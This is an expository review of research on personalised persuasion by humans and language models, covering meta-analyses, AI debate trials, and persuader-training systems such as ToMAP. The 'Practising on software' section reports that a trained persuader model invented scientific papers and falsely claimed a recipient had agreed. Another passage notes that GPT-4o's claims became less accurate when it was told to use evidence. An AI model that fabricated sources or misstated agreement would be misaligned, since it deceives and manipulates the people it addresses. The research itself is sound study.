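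The effects also varied from study to study. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study should fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could do worse in a new study. One of the 30 choices was whether to adapt a message to the recipient's culture, which is a form of matching. Adapting the message had an average effect of 0.073, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.36. If the effects follow a bell curve, the adapted message would do worse than the ordinary one in about three out of ten studies.

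Most of the other choices don't involve matching, so the review is only indirect evidence about it. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked whether a choice matters more under some conditions, such as with a certain type of audience or message. Even the most favourable single condition typically raised the effect by only 0.06. They could examine only conditions that are easy to identify from published studies, and they say that subtler ones may matter more.

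Only two choices had an interval entirely above zero. One was giving more evidence instead of less, which had an average effect of 0.225, slightly above the figure for matching motives. The other was "disrupt-then-reframe", in which a persuader words a request confusingly and then adds a simple reason to agree. Neither requires knowing anything about the recipient, which fits the rival account that some messages work on nearly everybody.

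### The cost of guessing wrong

A persuader who tries to match a message to the recipient may misjudge the recipient, a risk that a general message avoids. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, argue that studies often mix up the benefit of a matched message with the harm of a mismatched one. Suppose a general message moves people by five points, a matched one by six and a mismatched one by two. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages will find a difference of four points, though matching adds just one point over the general message. In one of their experiments, with 1,101 American adults, messages that clashed with people's political values did more harm than matching messages did good.

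A persuader can work out how sure they need to be. If a correct match gains *g* points over the general message, a wrong one loses *l*, and the persuader is right with probability *q*, matching pays on average only when:

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

With the invented numbers above, *g* is 1 and *l* is 3, so the persuader has to be right more than 75% of the time. If they are less sure than that, they should use the general message or ask.

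In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people, comparing climate change messages that fitted a person's actual top moral value with messages that assumed the wrong one. Messages that fitted the actual value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about the climate and support for climate policies, whatever people's politics. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

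Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. This can be consistent with the surveys behind moral reframing, because conservatives can care more about purity than liberals do and still care most about compassion. But a persuader who appeals to purity because the recipient is conservative will often miss what matters most to that person, while an appeal to compassion would suit most people on both sides. *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 American adults, gives even less support to matching. It reports that climate messages that fitted people's moral values did no better, but that people found mismatched messages less effective.

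In a much larger trial, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title, a message about protecting the purity of American land was among the more effective. Appeals to purity are supposed to work especially well on conservatives, but Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little between parties, so the purity message may simply have been a good message for people in general.

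None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a test of 17 interventions with more encouraging results. A message about the "purity and sanctity" of the land moved Republicans to take financial action, such as donating. The most consistently effective of the 17, a message telling people that collective action has worked before and feels good, also did so, although it was not written for Republicans.

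### Language models with personal data

Personalising messages used to be expensive because somebody had to write each version, but a language model can write a new one for every recipient. The first trials of such messages gave conflicting results, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recount in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write political messages using recipients' demographic and political details. The messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than messages written without those details. Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when they fitted people's psychological profiles. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT reword political adverts to suit different personalities, and found a slight advantage.

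In 2025, Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested four kinds of AI persuasion, including messages based on a person's traits and beliefs. All four changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that personalisation was much more persuasive than a single general message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a study of personalised advertising, describes the evidence as mixed, citing this work. Pooling the studies does not yet help settle the question, because only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

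The most widely quoted result in favour of personalisation comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Americans debated online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics ranged from whether to keep the penny in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

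The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of pairs, excluding ties. Its odds of being the more persuasive were therefore 81.2% higher than even.

This figure compares GPT-4 with personalisation data to humans without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. GPT-4 might have beaten humans even without the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the figure as the gain over a persuader without personalisation data, and as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The 2026 experiment personalised all its persuasive texts, so it cannot test whether personalisation helped.

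In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.7% higher odds of persuading people than human opponents did. Without the data, its odds were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant. Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's own odds by about 50% (1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50). If debates with the two versions were paired, the version with personal data would be more persuasive in about 60% of the pairs whose results differed. This gain is considerable but uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 26% to 161%.

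Human debaters who saw the same facts about their opponents did not detectably benefit. Like Feinberg and Willer's writers, they seem to have made little use of what they knew about the other person.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), published in November, still describes conflicting results, with some studies finding gains from tailoring messages to the recipient and others finding that it adds little to strong general prompts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in donation appeals across levels of personalisation, so their advantage in that setting does not seem to depend on knowing much about the donor.

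### What else makes an AI conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether the model had information about the participant.

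The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine further facts, including age, education, party and how important the person considered the issue. The researchers used these data to train either the persuading model or a separate reward model, which in this study predicted how far each possible reply would move the person. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one.

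| Change | Gain in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for models already trained by AI companies | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
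| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading one of its messages | 2.94 |
| Each additional fact-checkable claim | 0.30 |

Conversations under a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 8.34 points, so personalisation added about 5% to the effect. This was about as much as one and a half extra claims added. No method of personalisation gained more than one point in any of the experiments.

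How far training beats personalisation depends on the model. The reward model added 2.32 points for open-source models that the researchers had prepared for conversation themselves, but only 0.63 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Still, telling the model to use facts and evidence gained about five times as much as personalisation, and took only a change of instructions.

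The number of claims a model made in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but 62% of them were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% of its claims under other instructions.

Two of the instructions resemble methods a persuader with good theory of mind might use, and both did worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing. Unless the model had personal data or asked, it had to guess what the person valued, and Reinero and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong guess can make a message less persuasive. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the recipient's views before arguing. Asking first worked best in the example of the boy and the cat, but there the persuader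 didn't know what the boy feared, could give only one reply, and was assumed to lose nothing by asking. These conversations lasted at most ten turns, so a model that used several to listen had fewer left for evidence.

The small gain from personalisation also casts some doubt on the older experiments on matching. If we assume that ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of r = 0.20 comes to about ten points, more than a whole conversation achieved under the basic instruction. Some of the difference is probably because the older experiments compared matched messages with ones that clashed with people's motives. Small samples may explain more. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, but the typical study in their review had 161. Small studies that reach statistical significance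 tend to overestimate effects, and if researchers publish only those studies, the average published effect will be too high.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials of AI personalisation differ in what the model knew about the person and in the form of persuasion.

| Trial | What the model knew | Form | Gain over the same kind of AI persuasion without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political data | Message | None detected |
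| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Message | Statistically significant |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality traits | Advert | Slight |
| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Message | No clear gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Debate | Odds about 50% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Rating and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |

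Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies that found no gain from personalisation are compatible with the one that found a small gain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.43 points from about 91,000 conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Judging by that interval, a trial would need roughly 40,000 conversations to have a good chance of detecting a gain of this size, and a trial with a few thousand people would usually miss it.

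Salvi and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others, since the facts GPT-4 received about participants were no better than those Hackenburg and Margetts supplied. One possible explanation is that the researchers randomly assigned participants a side to argue. A woman who wanted to abolish the penny might have had to defend it. Her messages would then reveal little about her own views, so a hint such as her age or politics might have been more useful to GPT-4 than usual. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people spoke for themselves, and the model could learn a good deal from their replies even without personal data. Chance may also have enlarged Salvi and colleagues' estimate, because they had only about 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition.

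Salvi and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4 to use the facts about a person to tailor its arguments. A model that is only given those facts may ignore them, or mention them without changing its argument. To check this, researchers could deliberately give the model another participant's details. If its arguments are just as persuasive, either the model was not using the details or they didn't matter.

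The gain from personalising a message also depends on how good the general message is. If a general argument already answers the most common objections, a personalised one can add little. The persuader who tells the boy both that the cat is gentle and that it is clean covers two possible objections at once, and a language model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes does the same on a larger scale. Knowing which point to make helps more when the persuader can make only one.

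### Knowing who someone is and knowing why they disagree

A small gain in persuasion from using demographic data is weak evidence about how much it would help to know a person's objections, because those objections are hard to predict from demographic data. Two women of the same age, education and party may oppose a new railway for different reasons, one because of the cost and the other because it would run past her house.

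Suppose half of a railway's opponents worry about cost and half about noise, and a persuader can answer only one worry. As in the example of the cat, the persuader succeeds 90% of the time by answering the person's actual worry and 10% of the time otherwise. A persuader who guesses at random will succeed 50% of the time. One who knows each person's worry will succeed 90% of the time, an improvement of 40 percentage points. If demographic data let the persuader guess correctly for 60% of people, the success rate is 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), an improvement of only 8 points.

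If two objections are equally common, data that identify the right one with probability *q* provide a fraction 2*q* − 1 of the gain from full knowledge, regardless of how well the answers work. At 60% accuracy, this is one fifth. A trial of demographic data could therefore show a tiny gain whether knowing the objection was extremely useful or useless, so such a trial can't distinguish the two.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence against the idea that persuasive AI needs a detailed picture of the recipient. Their simplest method gave the model people's own explanations of their opinions, which are much closer to their actual objections than age or party. Even so, this increased persuasion by less than a point.

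However, people in the comparison group could also tell the model their objections. Conversations averaged seven turns, and a person who objects to the railway because of the noise can say so in the first reply. The personalised model had the objection from the start, while the other model could get it a minute later. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having the objection earlier, which may be much smaller than the benefit of having it at all. Hackenburg and colleagues measured personalisation only in conversations, so their estimate doesn't show how much knowing a person's reasons would improve a single message, where the persuader can't learn them from replies.

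The reward model is another reason for caution. It chose replies partly by what the person had said so far, so it could favour replies that responded to that person, even without personal data. For open-source models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for only about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from clearer or more confident writing, or from replies that fitted the person better. If better-fitting replies contributed, the table lists some of the benefit of responding to the individual under training instead of personalisation.

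People's explanations may also leave out what would change their minds. A man who writes that the railway is too expensive may really distrust the politicians behind it, in which case better cost estimates will not win him over. A persuader with causal theory of mind would look for the belief his opinion depends on, as the four- and five-year-olds in Sato and Wakebe's study had to do when only one of a mother's two beliefs about birds was her reason for refusing. The models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

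A more direct test would allow only one short message. Some persuaders would know the recipient's real objection, some would get someone else's, and some would know nothing and write the best general message they could. Moore and colleagues have run games in which some persuaders see what the recipient values and others have to find out. AI developers have reported gains from estimating objections, but in debates between models rather than with people.

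## Training language models to persuade with a model of the other side

Computer scientists built persuasive systems that modelled the recipient before language models could hold a long conversation. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, described a system that modelled how much a person believed each argument and what they were concerned about. Both matter, because a father may fully believe that puppies shed hair and not mind, so telling him about a breed that doesn't shed would waste a turn. The system used its model to choose what to say next, and in a study with human participants it did better than a baseline that ignored beliefs and concerns.

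Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. It predicted what the other players intended to do and planned its own moves and messages around those predictions. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined how well its messages persuaded people by comparing the moves a player first planned, the moves suggested in messages and the moves the player finally made. Cicero consistently outplayed human players but had difficulty persuading them. It seems that a system can predict its opponents well enough to beat them without being very good at changing what they do.

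### How ToMAP works

ToMAP (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader) is a language model that learns to persuade by practising on another language model. Han, Liu and You (2025) built it because they found that language models tend to repeat their own case and neglect the other side's. ICML, a machine learning conference, published a revised version of their paper, *ToMAP*, in 2026. The main persuader is a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It debates a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers instruct to disagree at first, and each side speaks three times. The 18,200 training claims come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

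Before each turn, the persuader receives three counterclaims, which are reasons someone might have for rejecting the claim, and an estimate of how far the recipient currently agrees with each one. The persuader model writes the counterclaims itself when prompted to explain why another debater would support the opposite view. A separate classifier produces the estimates. It converts the conversation and the counterclaim into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and a small neural network uses these numbers to choose one of five levels of agreement. Han and colleagues trained this network on earlier debates, after which they had asked the recipient model how far it agreed with such claims.

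In an example about the US vice presidency, the three counterclaims are that the vice president takes over if the president dies, can break ties in the Senate, and represents the country at ceremonies. The recipient's estimated agreement with them is 7, 4 and 8 out of 8. The persuader writes the counterclaims from the claim alone, so it anticipates objections that people in general might have, as an advertiser does. Only the estimates are specific to this recipient.

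Reinforcement learning then teaches the persuader to use the information, with a reward that depends on how far each argument moves the recipient. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the researchers ask the recipient to rate both, from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), and combine the ratings into a balanced score:

*S* = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

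A recipient that gives the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25. Suppose the persuader makes an argument, the recipient replies, and it now gives both statements 2. Its score is then 0.5. The reward is the change in the score divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

reward = (*S* after − *S* before) / (1 − *S* before), if the score rises

reward = (*S* after − *S* before) / *S* before, if the score falls

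In this case the reward is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. Moving a recipient from 0.75 to 1 is a shift of the same size but would earn a reward of 1, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to raise agreement that is already high. If the recipient's agreement fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward would be −0.5. Smaller rewards and penalties keep the output in the right format and discourage repetition and excessive length.

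The persuader receives its main reward for each turn separately, because the team found it hard to train on whole conversations. This does little to encourage questions. In the example of the boy and the cat, asking the boy about his worry helped the persuader choose the right reply. But the question alone would not make him keener to stroke the cat, so ToMAP would give it almost no reward and would reward only the next turn. ToMAP's classifier estimates what the recipient thinks, but the training does little to teach the persuader to find out by asking.

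### What the components added

Han and colleagues compare ToMAP with a persuader trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the two components. In the ICML version, with a Qwen model as the persuader, ToMAP's average agreement shift was 17.48 points out of 100, against 14.60 for plain reinforcement learning, a gain of 20%. With a LLaMa model, the figures were 24.35 and 21.76, a gain of 12%. In the earlier 2025 version, the Qwen average for plain reinforcement learning was lower, at 13.84, so the gain was larger, at 26%.

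The balanced score can change only in steps of 12.5 points, so a gain of 2.88 points is equivalent to slightly fewer than one in four conversations ending one step higher.

These averages combine recipients with very different results. The table shows the Qwen persuader's average shift across three collections of topics, calculated from the individual results. The first three rows come from the 2025 version, and the last two from an appendix to the later version.

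| Recipient | Untrained | Plain reinforcement learning | ToMAP | ToMAP's lead over plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| LLaMa 8B | 5.4 | 16.5 | 10.6 | −5.9 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | −0.1 |

ToMAP did well against the model it was trained against and against a larger Qwen model. Plain training worked much better against LLaMa 8B, and ToMAP's components made no difference against GPT-4o-mini. ToMAP had its biggest lead over plain training against Phi-4, but mostly because plain training had made the persuader much worse than the untrained model, which ToMAP beat by only about one point.

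Han and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between ToMAP and plain training over three trials, but those trials repeated the conversations with the same trained persuaders. The trials therefore don't measure how much the results would vary if the team trained each persuader again, and the two persuaders might differ partly by chance.

The most useful comparison varies the information ToMAP receives about the recipient. The researchers replaced the classifier's estimates with random numbers, with full agreement on every counterclaim, or with the recipient's true answers. They also trained a separate persuader that had the counterclaims but no estimates. All these tests used Qwen 7B as the recipient.

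| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 12.0 |
| Trained with counterclaims only | 11.9 |
| ToMAP with random estimates | 17.8 |
| ToMAP with every estimate set to full agreement | 18.1 |
| ToMAP with the classifier's estimates | 19.2 |
| ToMAP with the recipient's true answers | 19.1 |

ToMAP beat plain training by 7.2 points when it used real estimates of the recipient's attitudes, and by 5.8 points when the estimates were random. Four fifths of its advantage therefore did not depend on knowing what the recipient thought, and perfect knowledge added nothing beyond the real estimates. This suggests that the estimates matter less than Han and colleagues conclude. They consider the estimates crucial because ToMAP did better than the versions with missing or inaccurate ones, and the persuader trained with counterclaims alone did worst among those versions.

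Surprisingly, the true answers didn't help, even though the classifier was often wrong. It chose the right level of agreement 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between its estimates and the truth, was 1.62. That is only moderately better than always answering "neutral", which would give an error of 2 if all five levels were equally common in the test, as the researchers intended. GPT-4o did worse than that, with an error of 2.27.

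ToMAP did much better than the persuader with counterclaims alone, even though the estimates hardly mattered. It may have learned, by practising with estimates, a way of arguing that works on most recipients. During training, ToMAP wrote longer and longer private notes before each argument, while the other persuaders did not. The difference could also be due to chance in training. To find out, the researchers could train a persuader with random estimates from the start. If it matched ToMAP, information about the recipient would not explain the gain.

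The untrained model barely benefited from the counterclaims and estimates, and sometimes did worse with them. Removing them from the trained ToMAP usually reduced its success. This doesn't conflict with the small effect of accuracy, because a model trained to argue from a list may do badly without one whether or not the list is accurate.

Wrong estimates probably can't explain ToMAP's poor results against LLaMa 8B either. The classifier was trained only on debates with Qwen 7B, so its estimates for LLaMa may well have been wrong. But random estimates lowered ToMAP's score against Qwen by less than two points, so bad ones are unlikely to account for a deficit of nearly six. More likely, each persuader learned a style that works better on some models than on others.

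ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. When Han and colleagues let each side speak ten times instead of three, the persuader with plain training stopped making progress after the first few turns, while ToMAP kept shifting Qwen 7B's position and finished 10.6 points ahead. The plainly trained persuader had also begun to repeat itself towards the end of training. Varied arguments would help any persuader in a long debate, but they can't fully explain ToMAP's advantage, because the persuader with counterclaims alone also varied its arguments and did no better than the plainly trained one.

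When GPT-4o classified the arguments by technique, ToMAP's had fewer rhetorical flourishes than the untrained model's and more concessions, common ground and advance answers to objections. We would expect these techniques from a persuader that considers its listener. However, the comparison was with the untrained model, so plain reinforcement learning might have produced the same change.

### The child studies and the classifier

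Han and colleagues write that a persuader needs theory of mind because understanding another person's mental state is "fundamental to influencing it", and they cite psychological research on the link. In one of the cited studies, by Slaughter, Peterson and Moore, children tried to persuade a puppet to eat broccoli. Another, by McAlister and Cornwell (2009), is about children as the recipients of persuasion, so it does not directly support the idea that theory of mind makes someone a better persuader.

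Slaughter and colleagues counted the children's arguments but did not measure whether they would change anyone's mind. In ToMAP, the persuader with only counterclaims had the variety that the child study measured, but it was no more persuasive than one without counterclaims. The number of arguments would therefore have been a misleading measure of its success.

The puppet also gave its reasons for refusing, which a child with good theory of mind could use to choose an argument. The child wasn't given estimates of the puppet's attitudes, whereas ToMAP's persuader gets estimates of the recipient's attitudes from a classifier. A good result would therefore show that a model can learn to use such estimates, but not that it understands the recipient.

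The classifier itself has something closer to associative theory of mind. It has learned which conversations go with which answers, but not how one belief leads to another. This matters for choosing an argument, because people may agree with a counterclaim without caring about it. In the vice-presidency example, the estimate is highest for the claim about ceremonies, but few people would keep the office for that reason. They are more likely to worry about who would take over if the president died. Sato and Wakebe tested children on this problem, using the mother who held two beliefs about birds.

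ToMAP also does not model the other side's feelings. Barajas and colleagues found that affective rather than cognitive theory of mind was associated with better arguments in children, although the Italian study found the reverse. If Barajas and colleagues are right, a system that estimates only agreement lacks the part of theory of mind that is more useful for arguing. The child studies therefore gave Han and colleagues a reason to try modelling the other side, but little guidance on what to include in the model.

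### Mental states as notes, and training without them

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a model write down what the people in a conversation might believe, want, intend, feel and know before it replied. At each point in a conversation, the model wrote two sets of notes and two possible replies for each set. The researchers then simulated up to four further turns after each reply, and a second model scored how well both sides achieved their goals. The researchers kept the best notes and replies and trained the model to produce similar ones.

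They also trained a version on the winning replies without the notes, which makes it possible to test whether the notes add anything to ordinary training. The table shows how well agents achieved their goals in 14 difficult scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 10. Both sides used the same kind of agent.

| Version | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, but writes notes first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
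| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on notes and replies | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Training on notes as well as replies added 0.6 to 0.8 points. Even without training, these models improved when they wrote notes, unlike ToMAP's base model. But about a fifth of the trained agents' notes described the agents' own mental states. The researchers also did not compare the notes with other kinds, such as a plan or a summary of the conversation, so some of the benefit may come from reasoning before replying.

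It is also unclear how much of this is persuasion. Only 13 of the 90 scenarios in the full test involve persuading someone, and the training favoured conversations in which both sides got what they wanted, so an agent can do well by offering a compromise. When Hwang and colleagues paired their trained agents with untrained partners and scored them only on their own goals, the results were weaker. Averaged over four partners, the 7B agent scored 4.29, against 4.02 for an untrained agent that also wrote notes. The 3B agent scored 3.77, slightly below its untrained counterpart's 3.85.

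In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a persuader using an approach based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. The persuader had no component that estimated the recipient's attitudes during the conversation.

Suppose a father will buy a puppy only if he is at least 50% sure that it is calm, and he knows that 30% of the breeder's puppies are. With no further information he never buys, and if the breeder always reports the truth he buys 30% of the time. But the breeder could instead use a test that passes every calm puppy and three sevenths of the lively ones. The test would pass 60% of all puppies (30% calm and 30% lively), so a puppy that passes is 50% likely to be calm. The father would then buy 60% of the time, even if he knows how the test works.

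These numbers are invented, but the theory does require the breeder to know the father's starting belief and how sure he needs to be. If the father actually needs to be 60% sure, the same test never persuades him. So even a persuader who only selects information needs an accurate picture of the recipient. In training, Cheng and You give the persuader part of that picture in advance, by providing the recipient's starting beliefs and preferences.

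Over three rounds of conversation, reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's average gain against a Llama recipient from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. It also helped against recipients the model had not trained with, such as Mistral 7B, where the better of two training methods raised the gain from 1.34 to 1.67. The choice of recipient mattered far more than the training, since the untrained persuader moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama. Like ToMAP's plainly trained version, which also improved on average, the persuader got better without a running estimate of the recipient's attitudes, but the study does not show how much such an estimate would have added.

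### Predicting the recipient's state

Other designers have kept an explicit estimate of the other side's mental state and tried to make better use of it. *BEDA* (2025) uses estimated beliefs to constrain what a model says in strategic conversations. In *MA²P* (2026), one module infers the recipient's beliefs, desires and unspoken concerns, and another uses them to turn a general strategy into a specific approach. For example, if the strategy is to appeal to authority and the recipient is worried about money, the system might emphasise insurance cover or an expert's endorsement.

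In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model infer whether the recipient was willing, then infer which beliefs explained this, and then choose a strategy. At each step, the model looked up similar moments in a collection of annotated dialogues. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of GPT-5, which did not have this collection.

| What the model had to predict | Qwen 8B with similar cases | GPT-5 |
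|---|---|---|
| The recipient's willingness | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| The recipient's beliefs | 54.6% | 21.8% |
| The persuader's next strategy | 39.8% | 22.8% |

The two systems were almost equally good at judging willingness, which has only three possible answers. They differed much more on beliefs and strategies, where an answer has to match the annotators' descriptions or categories. A model that sees past cases from the same collection can learn how the annotators tend to label things, which may explain some of its advantage.

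A prediction of the next strategy also counts as correct if it matches what the persuader in the dialogue did, even if that was not the best choice. Only 4.8% of the persuaders' strategies in this collection were questions about the recipient's concerns or motives, so a model that copies these persuaders will seldom find out why someone is refusing.

### Rewarding changes in belief

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, published in October 2026, Liu, Shen and colleagues use the recipient's beliefs to decide the persuader's reward. The persuader is given only the conversation, not an estimate of those beliefs.

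After each reply, the researchers make a temporary copy of the recipient model and ask it three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They score each question as the probability the copy gives to "yes" minus the probability it gives to "no", then delete the copy. The reward for that turn is half the change in the average score, so a rise from −0.4 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.3. The persuader also receives a judge model's score for its strategy and, at the end, a larger reward or penalty depending on whether the recipient accepts the proposal.

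In 120 test scenarios, this persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a version trained the same way but without the belief reward. It was rejected 9.2% of the time, about as often as other persuaders. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

The belief reward helps partly because it provides feedback when the final outcome provides none. If four attempts at the same scenario all end without a decision, a reward based only on the outcome doesn't distinguish the one that came closest. Some other turn-by-turn score might also solve this problem. For a language model too, changing an attitude is different from securing a commitment, and too much weight on beliefs did harm. When Liu and colleagues doubled that weight, the persuader moved the recipient's beliefs just as far but won full acceptance only 30%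 of the time.

The trained persuader asked an open question about the recipient's concerns in about 80% of its first turns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a decision. Its reward for an early question also depends on later turns, so this behaviour is much closer to planning theory of mind than anything ToMAP's reward encourages. But the untrained model also asked more questions at the start than later, so some of this behaviour may predate the training.

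The experiment's design also favored asking questions. The researchers gave each recipient one of four hidden kinds of resistance, such as a firmly held belief or a dislike of pressure, and wrote instructions that made each kind respond to a different approach. A persuader that discovered the recipient's kind of resistance was therefore bound to benefit. In the trials with human recipients, fitting the message to the person often made much less difference.

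### Practising on software

All these persuaders except Hadoux and colleagues' system and Cicero were tested mainly or entirely on simulated recipients. This is ToMAP's main limitation. In the ICML version, human experts' judgements of which arguments were persuasive agreed with the recipient model's, but the experts were judging transcripts of conversations between models, and nobody tried to persuade the experts themselves. The 45 people in Cheng and You's study also annotated transcripts, to check whether the recipient's changes of opinion were reasonable.

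A language model told to disagree has no history behind its opinion. It produces objections that are common in text, and another language model can predict those fairly well. Han and colleagues found that the persuader's counterclaims were similar in meaning to reasons the recipient models gave, scoring about 74% on a similarity measure, though any two arguments for the same position will have a good deal in common. A woman who opposes a railway because it would run past her house may have a reason that is not among the common objections.

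Training with simulated recipients may also reward tactics that would fail with people. In early experiments, ToMAP's persuader invented scientific papers and claimed that the recipient had agreed when it had not. A person could look up the paper or object that they had not agreed. Han and colleagues reduced these tricks by changing the prompts and rewards, but they describe this as a heuristic solution.

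Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared simulated recipients with real ones. They asked people to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their ratings, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then went part of the way back. Language models given ordinary instructions for simulating recipients did not reproduce these patterns. A judge model rated them about 65 out of 100 for resembling humans, compared with 80 for the real participants and 81 for a simulator that kept an explicit network of related beliefs. The ordinary simulator also moved towards a naive persuader's position, while the one with the belief network moved away from it. The ranking of the top persuaders depended on the simulator, so a system that is best at persuading one simulator may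 not be the best at persuading people.

Persuaders also appear much less capable when recipients are more demanding. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) is a benchmark whose simulated recipients draw on psychology and past experiences. The best of three methods succeeded 37% of the time on it when DeepSeek played both persuader and recipient. The same method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three other benchmarks. The benchmarks count success differently, which may explain some of the gap.

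The comparison between true and random estimates would be fairly easy to repeat with people. Volunteers would rate the counterclaims to claims they reject, and ToMAP would then try to persuade them of those claims. It would receive the actual ratings for half of the volunteers and random numbers for the other half. Any difference in agreement shift between the two groups would show how much ToMAP gains from knowing what a person thinks.

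## Testing whether language models plan around what a person knows and wants

If a language model could work out what a person knows and wants, it would have little need for a separate component that estimates this. Researchers first tested for this ability with the kind of story psychologists use to test children, and models soon passed. But a model that can answer questions about a character's beliefs may still be unable to use what a person believes to persuade them. The most direct evidence on this comes from MindGames, a game in which the persuader may have to find out what the recipient values before choosing what to say.

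### Stories and multiple-choice questions

Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 new false-belief stories, which a research assistant wrote so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this result alongside an earlier warning from Tomer Ullman, who made small changes to such stories that removed the false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but often answered the altered ones as if the character were still mistaken.

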